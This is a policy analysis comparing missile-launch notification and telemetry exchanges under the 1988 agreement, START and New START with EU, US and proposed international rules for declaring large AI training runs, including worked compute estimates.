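# Missile-treaty notifications and telemetry exchange as models for declaring AI training runs in advance

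## What the missile treaties exchanged and what declaring a training run means

Between 1971 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed a series of agreements to share information about their long-range nuclear missiles. The agreements covered planned launches, the number, locations and serial numbers of each side's missiles, and the measurements taken by onboard instruments during test flights. Declaring an AI training run would similarly involve a developer, or the government of the country it works in, telling an outside party about a large computation that produces an AI model, perhaps before it starts. The European Union already requires a form of this from companies, but declarations between states remain a proposal.

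### The missiles, and how each side watched them

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. It is kept in an underground silo or, in some Soviet and Russian types, on a truck or railway car. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) serves the same purpose but is fired from under water. Both countries fire these missiles from time to time to test them, train crews and keep the missiles reliable, the reasons given in a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). To a radar operator on the other side, the first minutes of a test can look much like the first minutes of an attack.

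Each side watched the other with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes them as the tools the two countries first agreed to rely on. Under SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty whose text the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, each side would check on the other with its own sensors, not interfere with the other's, and not deliberately hide what those sensors were meant to observe.

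These sensors supplied most of the information that the two governments needed to check compliance with their treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). From the 1980s, the treaties added data exchanges, notifications, and on-site inspections to confirm what the other side had sent. A government that received a missile declaration could therefore usually compare it with its own information, and the sender knew this.

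### Four kinds of exchange

In an advance notice, one side tells the other what will happen, where and when. Under the 1988 launch agreement, each side gives the other the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours before a launch.

A standing declaration is a list of all the items and sites that an agreement covers, which the parties exchange at the start and then keep up to date. SALT II's declaration gave only totals in ten categories (launchers of ICBMs, launchers of SLBMs, heavy bombers and so on), which delegates were to revise at regular meetings. New START, the last of the treaties, had a much fuller list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the database held the numbers, types and locations of the weapons, and each side updated it whenever it moved forces between declared sites.

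A unique identifier is a serial number that no other item shares. The first START treaty required one only for mobile ICBMs, which are the easiest to lose track of. New START extended the requirement to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber under its limits. An inspector at a base could read the number on a missile and look for it in that base's list.

Telemetry is the stream of measurements, such as speed, acceleration and the performance of each rocket stage, that a missile broadcasts or records during a test flight. The missile's engineers use it to learn how the test went. A foreign listener can also learn a good deal from it if the signal is unencrypted and the listener has the interpretive data, which explains which part of the signal holds which measurement. Under the first START treaty, the two sides agreed not to encrypt the signal or otherwise deny access to it. New START allowed up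 to five exchanges a year, and the Congressional Research Service reports that in practice the parties made one. They exchanged the data to give each other some view of what their missiles could do, and didn't need it to check any particular limit in New START.

### The agreements in order

On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union first promised to announce missile launches. They did so in the Accident Measures agreement, published by the U.S. Department of State as the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Article 4 required each side to announce only launches that would fly beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. A 1972 naval agreement indirectly covered launches into international waters. According to an account on the Federation of American Scientists website, the launching side issued a warning to ships and aircraft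 that closed an area of sea, but it did not have to say that the hazard was a missile.

SALT II would have gone further, but the United States never ratified it. President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to postpone considering it. Even in force, the treaty would not have required notice of a single ICBM launched from a test range and landing in the same country, and its article on launch notices did not cover SLBMs.

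President Reagan proposed in 1982 that each side announce every launch of either type, and negotiators wrote the idea into the draft of a new treaty, START. Meanwhile, on 15 September 1987, the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to carry such messages, connected by a satellite fax link that began operating on 1 April 1988. The U.S. Department of State says the centers' principal function is to pass on the information and notices that the various agreements call for. The centers have no role in managing a crisis.

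In May 1988, while START was still being negotiated, the United States suggested removing the launch notifications from the draft and signing them as a separate agreement. The two foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 31 May, and it took effect the same day. START, now usually called START I, was signed in 1991, entered into force in 1994 and expired on 5 December 2009. New START took effect on 5 February 2011, and in 2021 the parties extended it by five years, the most its text allowed. Russia stopped taking part in some of its verification measures in 2023, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) recounts, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. The 1988 launch notification agreement has no expiry date and was reportedly still operating in May 2026.

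### Two reasons to give notice, and what a notice is not

Negotiators could separate the launch notice from START because it did not depend on any limit, so nobody had to count anything. The notice was meant to keep one side from misreading what the other was doing. The preamble of the 1988 agreement refers to war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". Both sender and receiver want to avoid such a mistake. A government about to test a missile wants the other side to know that it is a test, and the other side can soon check the message against its radar data.

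The second purpose is to make a limit checkable, and here the sender may have a reason to lie. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. A side that wanted more could try to hide spare mobile missiles, a worry that went back to the 1980s. The START treaties addressed this by combining the exchanges. Suppose the list places missile number 417 at one base. If its owner moves it, the owner has to send a notice, and the list changes. Inspectors who then visit either base know which numbers to expect. A hidden spare is not on the list, so the other side could catch it whenever it is moved or an inspection takes place nearby. The notice is therefore only about as useful as the satellites and inspectors that can contradict it.

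START I also required notice of flight tests. Besides the date and the launch and impact areas, the notice had to include the radio frequencies on which the missile would broadcast its telemetry. The same message could therefore keep the other side from mistaking the launch for an attack and let it know which frequencies to monitor.

A country giving either kind of notice is not asking for permission. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the 1988 agreement gives the receiving country no right to object to a launch or delay it, and it lets the sender decide how large an impact area to announce. It also sets no limit on the number of missile tests. New START did set caps, but it gave neither country a general veto. A country that converted a bomber or launcher so that it no longer counted toward the caps might have to show the other side how it had done so, but the other side could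 not reject the method. Similarly, a law that requires a company to announce a large training run does not by itself let anyone forbid the run or limit its size.

### Training runs and how to measure them

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets or changes them. A run may be continuous or split into stages, such as a long first stage on general text followed by shorter ones that adjust the model's behavior.

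The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is different from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The proxy is rough because a newer training method can get more capability out of the same number of operations, and a FLOP threshold doesn't capture that gain. Arms negotiators also accepted rough measures. New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry.

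There are two common ways to estimate training compute, and the European Commission (2025) covers both in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The first starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. Sayssa (2025), in *Training compute*, quotes the Commission's version of the rule, that compute is typically proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Computing the model's output takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This count fits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for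 those N has to be the number of active parameters. The abstract in the library record for *Training compute thresholds* lists such complex architectures among the difficulties and calls for standard methods.

The second estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

A chip's peak rate is the speed it could reach if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in training, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

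An invented example gives a sense of scale. A company plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, and utilisation is 0.4. Together the chips deliver

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and the run takes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

If the model is dense and has 10^12 parameters, the first formula gives 5 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12), or about 8.3 × 10^13 tokens of text.

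The two formulas differ in how much an outsider could learn about their inputs. An outsider who counted the chips and timed the run correctly, but could only place utilisation between 0.3 and 0.5, would estimate this run at between 3.75 × 10^26 and 6.25 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a very large run from a small one, but too wide to show whether a run fell just under a threshold. The numbers of parameters and tokens are internal to the company. If the company reports them as well, its two estimates should agree, and the receiver can ask about any gap between them.

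An ICBM's flight lasts about half an hour, so a launch notice describes an event that will hardly change once it has begun. The example training run lasts nearly five months, and the company can add chips, stop early or alter the plan during that time, so a declaration sent before the start is partly a forecast.

### Who would declare, and to whom

In the simpler case, a company reports to a public authority. According to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The example run passes this threshold in just under three days. Such an authority has the legal power to ask for records and penalise a company that lies.

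The other case, in which one state reports to another, is closer to the missile treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart sets out how states might check an agreement to halt or limit AI development, and suggests that inspectors could visit data centres to count chips under an arrangement like START. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it is considering the most demanding use, a ban that some states will try to evade. The *Summary* notes that a domestic regulator would not need some of these tools, because companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. The United States could not fine Russia for suspending its part in New START. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid and announced countermeasures,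 but Russia did not resume its data exchanges before the treaty ended.

Under the missile treaties, the two governments owned their missiles and knew what they had, but private companies carry out much of the training of large AI models. A government cannot report a run it has not heard about, so declarations between states would probably have to depend on companies reporting to their own governments. The receiving state could also observe less for itself than under the missile treaties. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, so MIRI looks to other signs, such as power draw and network traffic.

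Each of the four forms of exchange would have a counterpart for training runs: a message before the run begins, a standing list of data centres and chips, a serial number on every chip, and records of the run itself. The question is which of these could work, given how each form fared between Washington and Moscow.

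## Advance notice of missile launches

Advance notice of launches is the only one of the four forms of exchange that Washington and Moscow still carry out. It is based on the 1988 launch agreement, which has six short articles and requires little of either side.

### What the 1988 agreement requires

The main duty, in Article I, is to give 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of "any" ICBM or SLBM launch, so a country must announce even a launch between two of its own test ranges. It does not have to give the hour, the type of missile, the number of warheads or the reason for the launch.

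Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. If the named day counts as the first, a government that names 10 March can launch as late as 13 March without sending another notice. Missile tests often slip because of weather or technical faults, and this rule spares both sides repeated corrections. The sender need not report a cancellation either, so the other side may wait four days for a launch that has been cancelled.

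Article III sets how exact the notice has to be. For a missile launched from land, the sender names the launch area. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum research institute, describes this as the "precise" area, but that word does not appear in the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. For a launch from a submarine, the sender names only a quarter of an ocean, or a particular sea or bay. Missile submarines survive by staying hidden, and giving an exact position a day ahead would show the other navy where to look.

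The notice must give the impact area in geographic coordinates, either as the corners of a shape or as the centre and radius of a circle. Of the three items in the notice, the impact area is the most useful for telling a test from an attack, because a warhead heading for an announced area of ocean is not aimed at a city. However, the sender chooses the size of the area, which could be too large to help a radar operator much.

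Under the last three articles, the two sides hold consultations when both want them, and their duties under other agreements stay the same. Either country can leave, but only after 12 months' written notice, so neither can lawfully end the exchange suddenly during a dispute.

START I built on the 1988 agreement in 1991. The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty Between the United States*, the part of START I that lists the messages the two sides owed each other, required the same kind of notice for every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM. It expressly included prototypes and missiles that carry objects into the upper atmosphere or space. A converted ICBM carrying a satellite looks much like any other ICBM as it climbs, so without notice the other side could have mistaken the launch for an attack.

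START I also required the sender to give the telemetry frequencies to the nearest megahertz, the type of modulation (the way the radio signal carries the data), and whether the test would use encryption or encapsulation (storing the data in a capsule on board instead of broadcasting it). Alberque and colleagues count the type of missile among the additions as well, but the protocol's paragraph on flight tests does not require it. These extra duties lapsed with START I on 5 December 2009 and New START did not bring them back, though the three items from 1988 remained.

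### From one center to the other

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which carry the notices, grew out of a more ambitious proposal. In November 1983, as Alberque and colleagues recount, a working group in the US Congress suggested "crisis control centres" in the two capitals. They would have handled routine notices and given the two governments a reliable line in an emergency. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva in November 1985 to study the idea. The centers their governments set up two years later took on the routine work but not the emergency role. Translators and specialists staff them, and over time the two sides sent more of their arms-control messages through them. A 1989 agreement added a requirement to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year.

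Suppose Russia plans to test an ICBM on 10 March. The armed forces set the date, the launch area and the coordinates of the impact area, and the Moscow center must send these details to the Washington center at least 24 hours before the launch. The Washington staff pass the notice to the people who watch for missile launches, who can compare it with what their sensors show once the missile is launched. If the date, the launch location and the predicted point of impact all match, they have good reason to treat the launch as a test. Without a notice, they would have reason to worry within minutes.

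The 1988 agreement covers this route only as far as the receiving center. It sets no deadline for the staff there to pass a notice on, does not specify who should get it, and does not require the staff to confirm receipt. Each government has to organise the last step itself.

In January 1995, scientists launched a Norwegian research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. Russian officers mistook the rocket for an attack with American submarine-launched missiles. By most accounts, the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before the officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

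The 1988 agreement did not apply to this launch, because Norway is not a party to it and a research rocket is not an ICBM. The case therefore does not count against the agreement. Norway had given notice of the launch, and the notice made no difference to the radar crew. But the same failure could happen to a notice sent through the centers.

### The plan for a joint center

The incident strengthened the case for a fuller exchange. In September 1998, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to share information from their early-warning systems, the satellites and radars that detect launches. A June 2000 memorandum provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where Americans and Russians would work side by side, day and night. The center would have addressed the weakness of 1995, because an officer who saw a strange track on a screen could have asked a colleague from the other country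 about it.

Alberque and colleagues describe a phased plan. The two countries would first report their own ICBM and SLBM launches, using data from their warning systems. Later they would add some launches by third countries and other ballistic missiles, at first those that flew more than 1,500 kilometres and eventually those that flew more than 500. Each report on a missile would give its general class, the times and areas of launch and impact, and the direction of flight. The center needed 16 Americans and 19 Russians, plus 62 Russian support staff.

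A second memorandum, from December 2000, set out a new system of notices to go with the center. It covered all space launches as well as missiles, and it required notices both before and after each launch. The pre-launch notice had to arrive between 24 hours and 30 days before a four-day launch window opened, and the sender could extend the window with an hour's warning. The post-launch notice was due within 48 hours of the launch. Under the 1988 agreement, a receiver who sees no launch can only guess whether it was cancelled, and one who sees a launch gets no confirmation. The new system would at least have supplied the confirmation.

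Neither memorandum took effect. George W. Bush became president in 2001 and gave missile defence priority over these projects. The two governments also could not agree on who would pay for the center, who would be liable for accidents, or what tax rules would apply. Russia refused to carry out the second memorandum while the United States and NATO went ahead with missile defences in Europe. Talks resumed under President Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia broke the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

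In April 2008, Bush told President Putin he still worried that a test launch could cause a misunderstanding that led to nuclear war. Both men sounded hopeful about reaching some understanding, but Alberque and colleagues found no evidence that they reached one.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

A third scheme, the Hague Code of Conduct of November 2002, was meant to spread the practice to the rest of the world. It is a political commitment that any state can join. Members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the vehicle's general class, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They also report each year on their missile policies, their test sites and the previous year's launches.

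The membership is almost certainly 145 states. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) gives this figure, as does the diplomatic statement of August 2026 that it discusses. Alberque and colleagues give 145 in one place and 154 in another. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel are among the non-members.

The code is looser than the 1988 agreement. According to the consortium, it sets no firm deadline for notices and does not firmly define which missiles and rockets it covers. A member that sends a notice an hour before launch, or leaves out a missile it considers too small, may be able to argue that it has complied.

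The two largest missile powers followed it unevenly. The United States delayed its notices because it wanted the bilateral arrangements of 2000 in place first. Russia started sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not complying. The United States began in June 2010, partly to encourage Russia to resume. Members keep the information confidential, so Alberque and colleagues could not establish from public sources how well either country has complied since.

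### The launch notices since 2023

Notices under the 1988 agreement continued through all of this. Alberque and colleagues report no publicly known disruption since the agreement took effect, and they cite the State Department's position in April 2025 that it remains in force independently of New START. In October 2023, eight months after Russia stopped carrying out New START, its Foreign Ministry said it was still notifying the United States of launches. Russia even gave notice in 2024 before it fired the Oreshnik, a missile with a shorter range than an ICBM, at Ukraine.

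Outsiders cannot check these claims notice by notice, because the two governments keep most of the compliance data confidential. Alberque and colleagues infer that the exchange still works, since neither side has accused the other of breaking it. Silence alone would be weak evidence, because a government might complain in private. It is stronger evidence here because both governments have complained publicly about other agreements, Washington about the INF Treaty and Moscow about the Hague Code.

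The first known test of the exchange without New START came on 12 May 2026, when Russia launched a Sarmat, its new heavy ICBM. Asked whether Russia had notified the United States and other countries, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told the Russian state news agency TASS, "Of course". TASS added that Russia's center works "in automatic mode". This is only Russia's account of its own conduct, though the EU consortium also wrote in August that the two countries were fulfilling the 1988 agreement. The missile's first successful flight, in April 2022, ended at the Kura test range in Kamchatka, according to Vedomosti's *Песков*. Because Kura is on Russian territory, SALT II would not have required notice of that flight, but the 1988 agreement did.

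Two months after the Sarmat test, a Chinese launch started a wider argument about advance notice. On 6 July 2026, a Chinese nuclear submarine fired what appeared to be a ballistic missile into the Pacific, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches*. The EU consortium cites Taiwanese sources who place the impact about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had told them beforehand. The US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and contained too little detail.

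On 11 August, the United States and 40 other countries answered with a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. They called on all countries that launch ICBMs, SLBMs or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice, according to the full text published by Latvia's Foreign Ministry. The deadline matches the one in the 1988 agreement, and the description of what the notice should contain follows the Hague Code almost word for word. The signatories also asked for clear warnings to ships and aircraft around the expected impact area. They argued that such arrangements "do not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs."

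China did not accept this. Gokce (2026), in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*, reported that its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that geopolitical calculations should not hijack Beijing's goodwill in giving notice. According to the EU consortium, he also said that China had given some notices voluntarily, and that neither this practice nor a code it had never joined could bind it.

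Russia's Foreign Ministry replied on 22 August in comments to TASS, calling the demands legally unfounded and muddled and accusing the signatories of disrespect towards the conference. It did not reject the idea of notices. RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports that the ministry did not consider the call to be addressed to Russia, because Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States. Gazeta.Ru's *МИД России отреагировал на призыв США уведомлять о ракетных пусках* (2026) adds that the ministry pointed to Russia's membership of the Hague Code and remarked that the statement's emphasis on the Asia-Pacific made it easy to see which states were meant. The ministry cited the exchange with Washington in its own defence, although it could have used the quarrel as a reason to end it.

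### Why the 1988 agreement has lasted

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries tend to last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail because the parties have too few security interests in common. The Joint Data Exchange Center fits this conclusion well. It needed premises, a budget, almost a hundred staff and rules on tax and liability, all of which the two governments could argue about. A launch notification was a message with a date and two areas, so it raised none of these issues.

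Modest requirements can't be the whole reason, though. The Hague Code requires little more than the 1988 agreement does, yet the United States and Russia each went years without sending notices under the Code. India and Pakistan's agreement is also fairly modest, and each country accuses the other of failing to give notice of some launches.

A second explanation is that launches are visible anyway. Russia and the United States can both detect a long-range missile soon after launch, so a notification reveals little that the sender could have kept secret for long, and the receiver will quickly notice if one is missing. But a day's warning does let the other side move ships and aircraft into position to observe the test. China has refused a formal agreement with the United States partly for this reason, citing operational security and intelligence gathering. Visibility also does little to explain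 the differences between the schemes, since a launch is just as visible under the Hague Code. And the likelihood of being noticed deters a breach only if the sender cares about the consequences.

The United States and Russia most clearly share the danger of a mistake. A government that wrongly believes it is under attack has only minutes to decide whether to fire back. The country that launched the test would be the target of that retaliation, so it has a strong interest in having the other side read its notice and believe it. That interest was just as strong when the two governments let the joint center fail, but by then the 1988 notices had already removed much of the danger from the launches that mattered most. The center would have reduced the danger further, but it would have required much more of both governments. The Hague Code likewise added little between two countries that were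 already notifying each other. Russia could therefore stop its notices under the code in 2008 as a protest with hardly any extra risk of an American misreading, whereas stopping the 1988 notices would have been more dangerous.

This account fits the cases, but there are few of them, and how the negotiators drafted the agreement may have mattered as much. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union refused to agree to such measures outside a full arms treaty. In 1988 it accepted a separate agreement, so the launch notices did not end with START I in 2009 or with New START in 2026. The telemetry items that START I added to the notices did end with that treaty. The 1989 agreement on bomber exercises also began as part of the START talks, became a separate agreement and is still in force.

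Routine may also have helped. Alberque and colleagues suggest that the 1972 naval agreement on incidents at sea has survived because the two navies negotiated it and run it themselves, at some distance from politics. The staff of the two centers do similarly technical work, and sending each notice requires no political decision.

### How far a training run meets the same conditions

A notice of a training run could reveal just as little. For the example run, the company might give the start date, the country where the chips are and the planned total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It could withhold the exact site and the model's design, much as a navy names only the quarter of an ocean from which it will launch a missile. The notice wouldn't have to depend on any limit on training, so governments could agree on it separately and without an end date, as they did for missile launches in 1988.

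The four-day rule would be harder to copy, because the plan for a training run can change long after the run starts. The company would have to send updates, and each one would reveal more and give the two sides more to disagree about.

Visibility is the condition that a training run plainly fails. Nothing like a missile's hot exhaust marks the start of a run, and even a data centre's power use would show only that its chips are busy, when they could equally be running a finished model for its users. A government that had received no notice could not conclude that no run had begun, and if it suspected one, it would have little evidence to counter a denial.

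Announcing a missile test also gives up less secrecy than announcing a training run would. The other side will learn of the test within minutes anyway, so the sender loses about a day of secrecy. Without notice, a company might keep a training run secret for the whole 145 days and for some time afterwards, so giving notice would tell competitors and rival governments something they might not otherwise learn.

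The interest in not being misread applies only partly to training runs, because no government has to decide within minutes whether another country's training run is an attack. Still, a government that wrongly suspects another of secretly training a very large model may press its own developers to move faster, and a truthful notice could reassure it. But a truthful notice of an unusually large run might instead prompt the receiver to start a larger one. Missile notices seldom create that problem, because the receiver gains nothing by firing a missile in reply.

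A delay in delivering the notice matters less for a training run than for a missile launch. A launch notice that sits in the wrong office for a week is useless, as the Norwegian one was. If the notice of the example run were delayed in the same way, the receiving government would still have about 138 days before the run ended. It would first have to decide who should read the notice, since no office watches for training runs the way a radar crew watches for missiles.

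## Advance notice of training runs in law and in proposals

The closest thing in current law to a launch notice for training runs is the two-week notification rule in Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, above 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The company developing it must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Announcing a missile launch gives a government no new duties, so it has less reason than a company to keep quiet.

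### When the European notice is due

The company must notify "without delay", and within two weeks at most. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, the two weeks start when the model passes the threshold or when "it becomes known" that it will. If passing the threshold were the only trigger, the notice for the example run could arrive almost 17 days after the run started.

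In practice, the two weeks for notifying the European Commission should start earlier. A company reserves its chips well before it uses them, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell it to estimate its total training compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then. If it is lower, the company has to track its compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission intends to enforce the Act on this reading.

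Even so, the notice may come after the run has begun. A company that makes its estimate three weeks before the start has to notify the Commission at least a week ahead. If it makes the estimate only the day before, it could wait until day 13 of the run, unless the Commission decided that this was not "without delay". By then the example run would have used about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 9% of its total.

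Erben and colleagues tried to estimate how early a company can know how much compute a training run will use. By their estimate, companies plan infrastructure three to twelve months before training, when the final amount of compute is still very uncertain. They run smaller trials two to six weeks before the start, then commit their chips and fix the configuration between a few days and two weeks before. Erben and colleagues favour this last point for the notice, because the company is by then nearly certain of the total and has used little of it. Their study is inconsistent, though. In the summary, they put the same certainty at one to three weeks before training and recommend a first notice three to four weeks before. All of these figures come from limited public information and informal talks with company employees.

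Any of them would usually give more warning than the 24 hours in the 1988 agreement. But officials can do less with an early notice, since they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend a fuller report once training ends and another when the model is final.

### What the notice contains, and whether anyone has sent one

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company reports its estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how it worked out the estimate. For the example run, it would report 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so the true total could be between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The company does not have to report a start date, a location or the number of chips. A missile launch notice, by contrast, gives a date and two areas but not the size of the missile.

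Erben and colleagues would add the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timetable. An official could use these details to repeat the company's calculation, and the AI Office could plan its own work around the run's dates.

The company can start training without waiting for a reply. It can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no large-scale risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If a company fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model as posing such a risk and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

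The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies that were already training a large model, or planning one for the European market, to send a notice within two weeks of that date. For the first year, it could not fine companies that failed to notify. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

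The AI Office used the first of these powers the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security and outside testing, and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By this description, neither set was about notices of training runs.

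The Commission does not appear to have published a count of the notices it has received. This is only weak evidence about whether companies are giving notice, because the Commission has promised to keep their information confidential and encourages them to talk informally with the AI Office during training. Some may have told it about runs without any public sign. Unlike a government that can detect missile launches by radar, the Commission cannot easily tell when a notice is missing.

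### The American rule that never took effect

The United States planned a different timetable, with companies reporting training runs they were planning as well as those under way. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to collect these reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports were also to cover the security around the training, who held the finished parameters, and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information from industry for national defence.

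In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on any run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the bureau's reason for asking about security: hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, and the government could not rely on a model without knowing it could withstand such attacks.

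A company that planned the example run six months ahead would normally have reported it once or twice before it began. If the company had instead decided on the run just after one report and started it before the next, it would have reported the run only once it was under way. That would be hard with 100,000 chips, unless the company already had them running and gave them a new task. For most very large runs, the quarterly system would have given earlier warning than the European one, but a less precise date. A missile notice on the same pattern would give the date of a test only as some time between April and September.

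Someone who wilfully broke the Defense Production Act's rules faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, although the threat of prison might matter to the person signing the report.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never became mandatory. Belfield still counted the order and the proposed rule among the "existing requirements" to share information before training. The 1988 agreement, which requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, has remained in force through every change of president since. The EU's rule is also harder to remove than an executive order, because Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act.

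American states have not filled the gap. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a company to announce a training run. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or have begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The larger ones must also send the state regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours to report an incident.

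### Two proposals that go further

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before and during training. They also promised to share with governments details they could not safely publish. Belfield lists what a company could share under this promise before a run starts: the expected start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the training data, the abilities and risks it expects, and its plan for monitoring the model during training. The company could also share the location, owner, power source and capacity of the data centre, its security measures, and the names of the people who will test the model and how much time they will have.

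He argues that the burden would be small, because companies already have all of this information. The warning would help outside testers plan their work and security agencies protect the site. It would also make a government less likely to first learn of a powerful model from a company's blog post and overreact. Several of the items can be checked against one another. A long run on many chips with a large dataset should produce a capable model, so a company that forecasts a weak one would need to explain why.

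Belfield is less helpful on which items to publish. He is clear that full details of security should go only to governments, but he sets out the commercial harm and public benefit of publishing dates and compute and says that someone must weigh them. The scheme also rests on a voluntary promise, with no deadline and no penalty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a far stricter treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop the development of AI far more capable than people at every mental task until there was a safe way to build it. Governments would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it started, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with exceptions for activities such as medical technology.

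The chips in the example run would pass 10^22 FLOP in a little over four minutes and 10^24 in about seven hours. The planned total is 500 times the limit, so this treaty would prohibit the run even with advance notice. Fairly small organisations could reach the lower threshold. Sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia training chip, would take about a week, and Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen at about $500,000 in 2025. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and because better methods will get more out of the same compute.

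The report would have to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. Staff of a joint technical body would examine the code and data under supervision, with a record of who had looked at what. Both the American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing. During training, the joint body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause.

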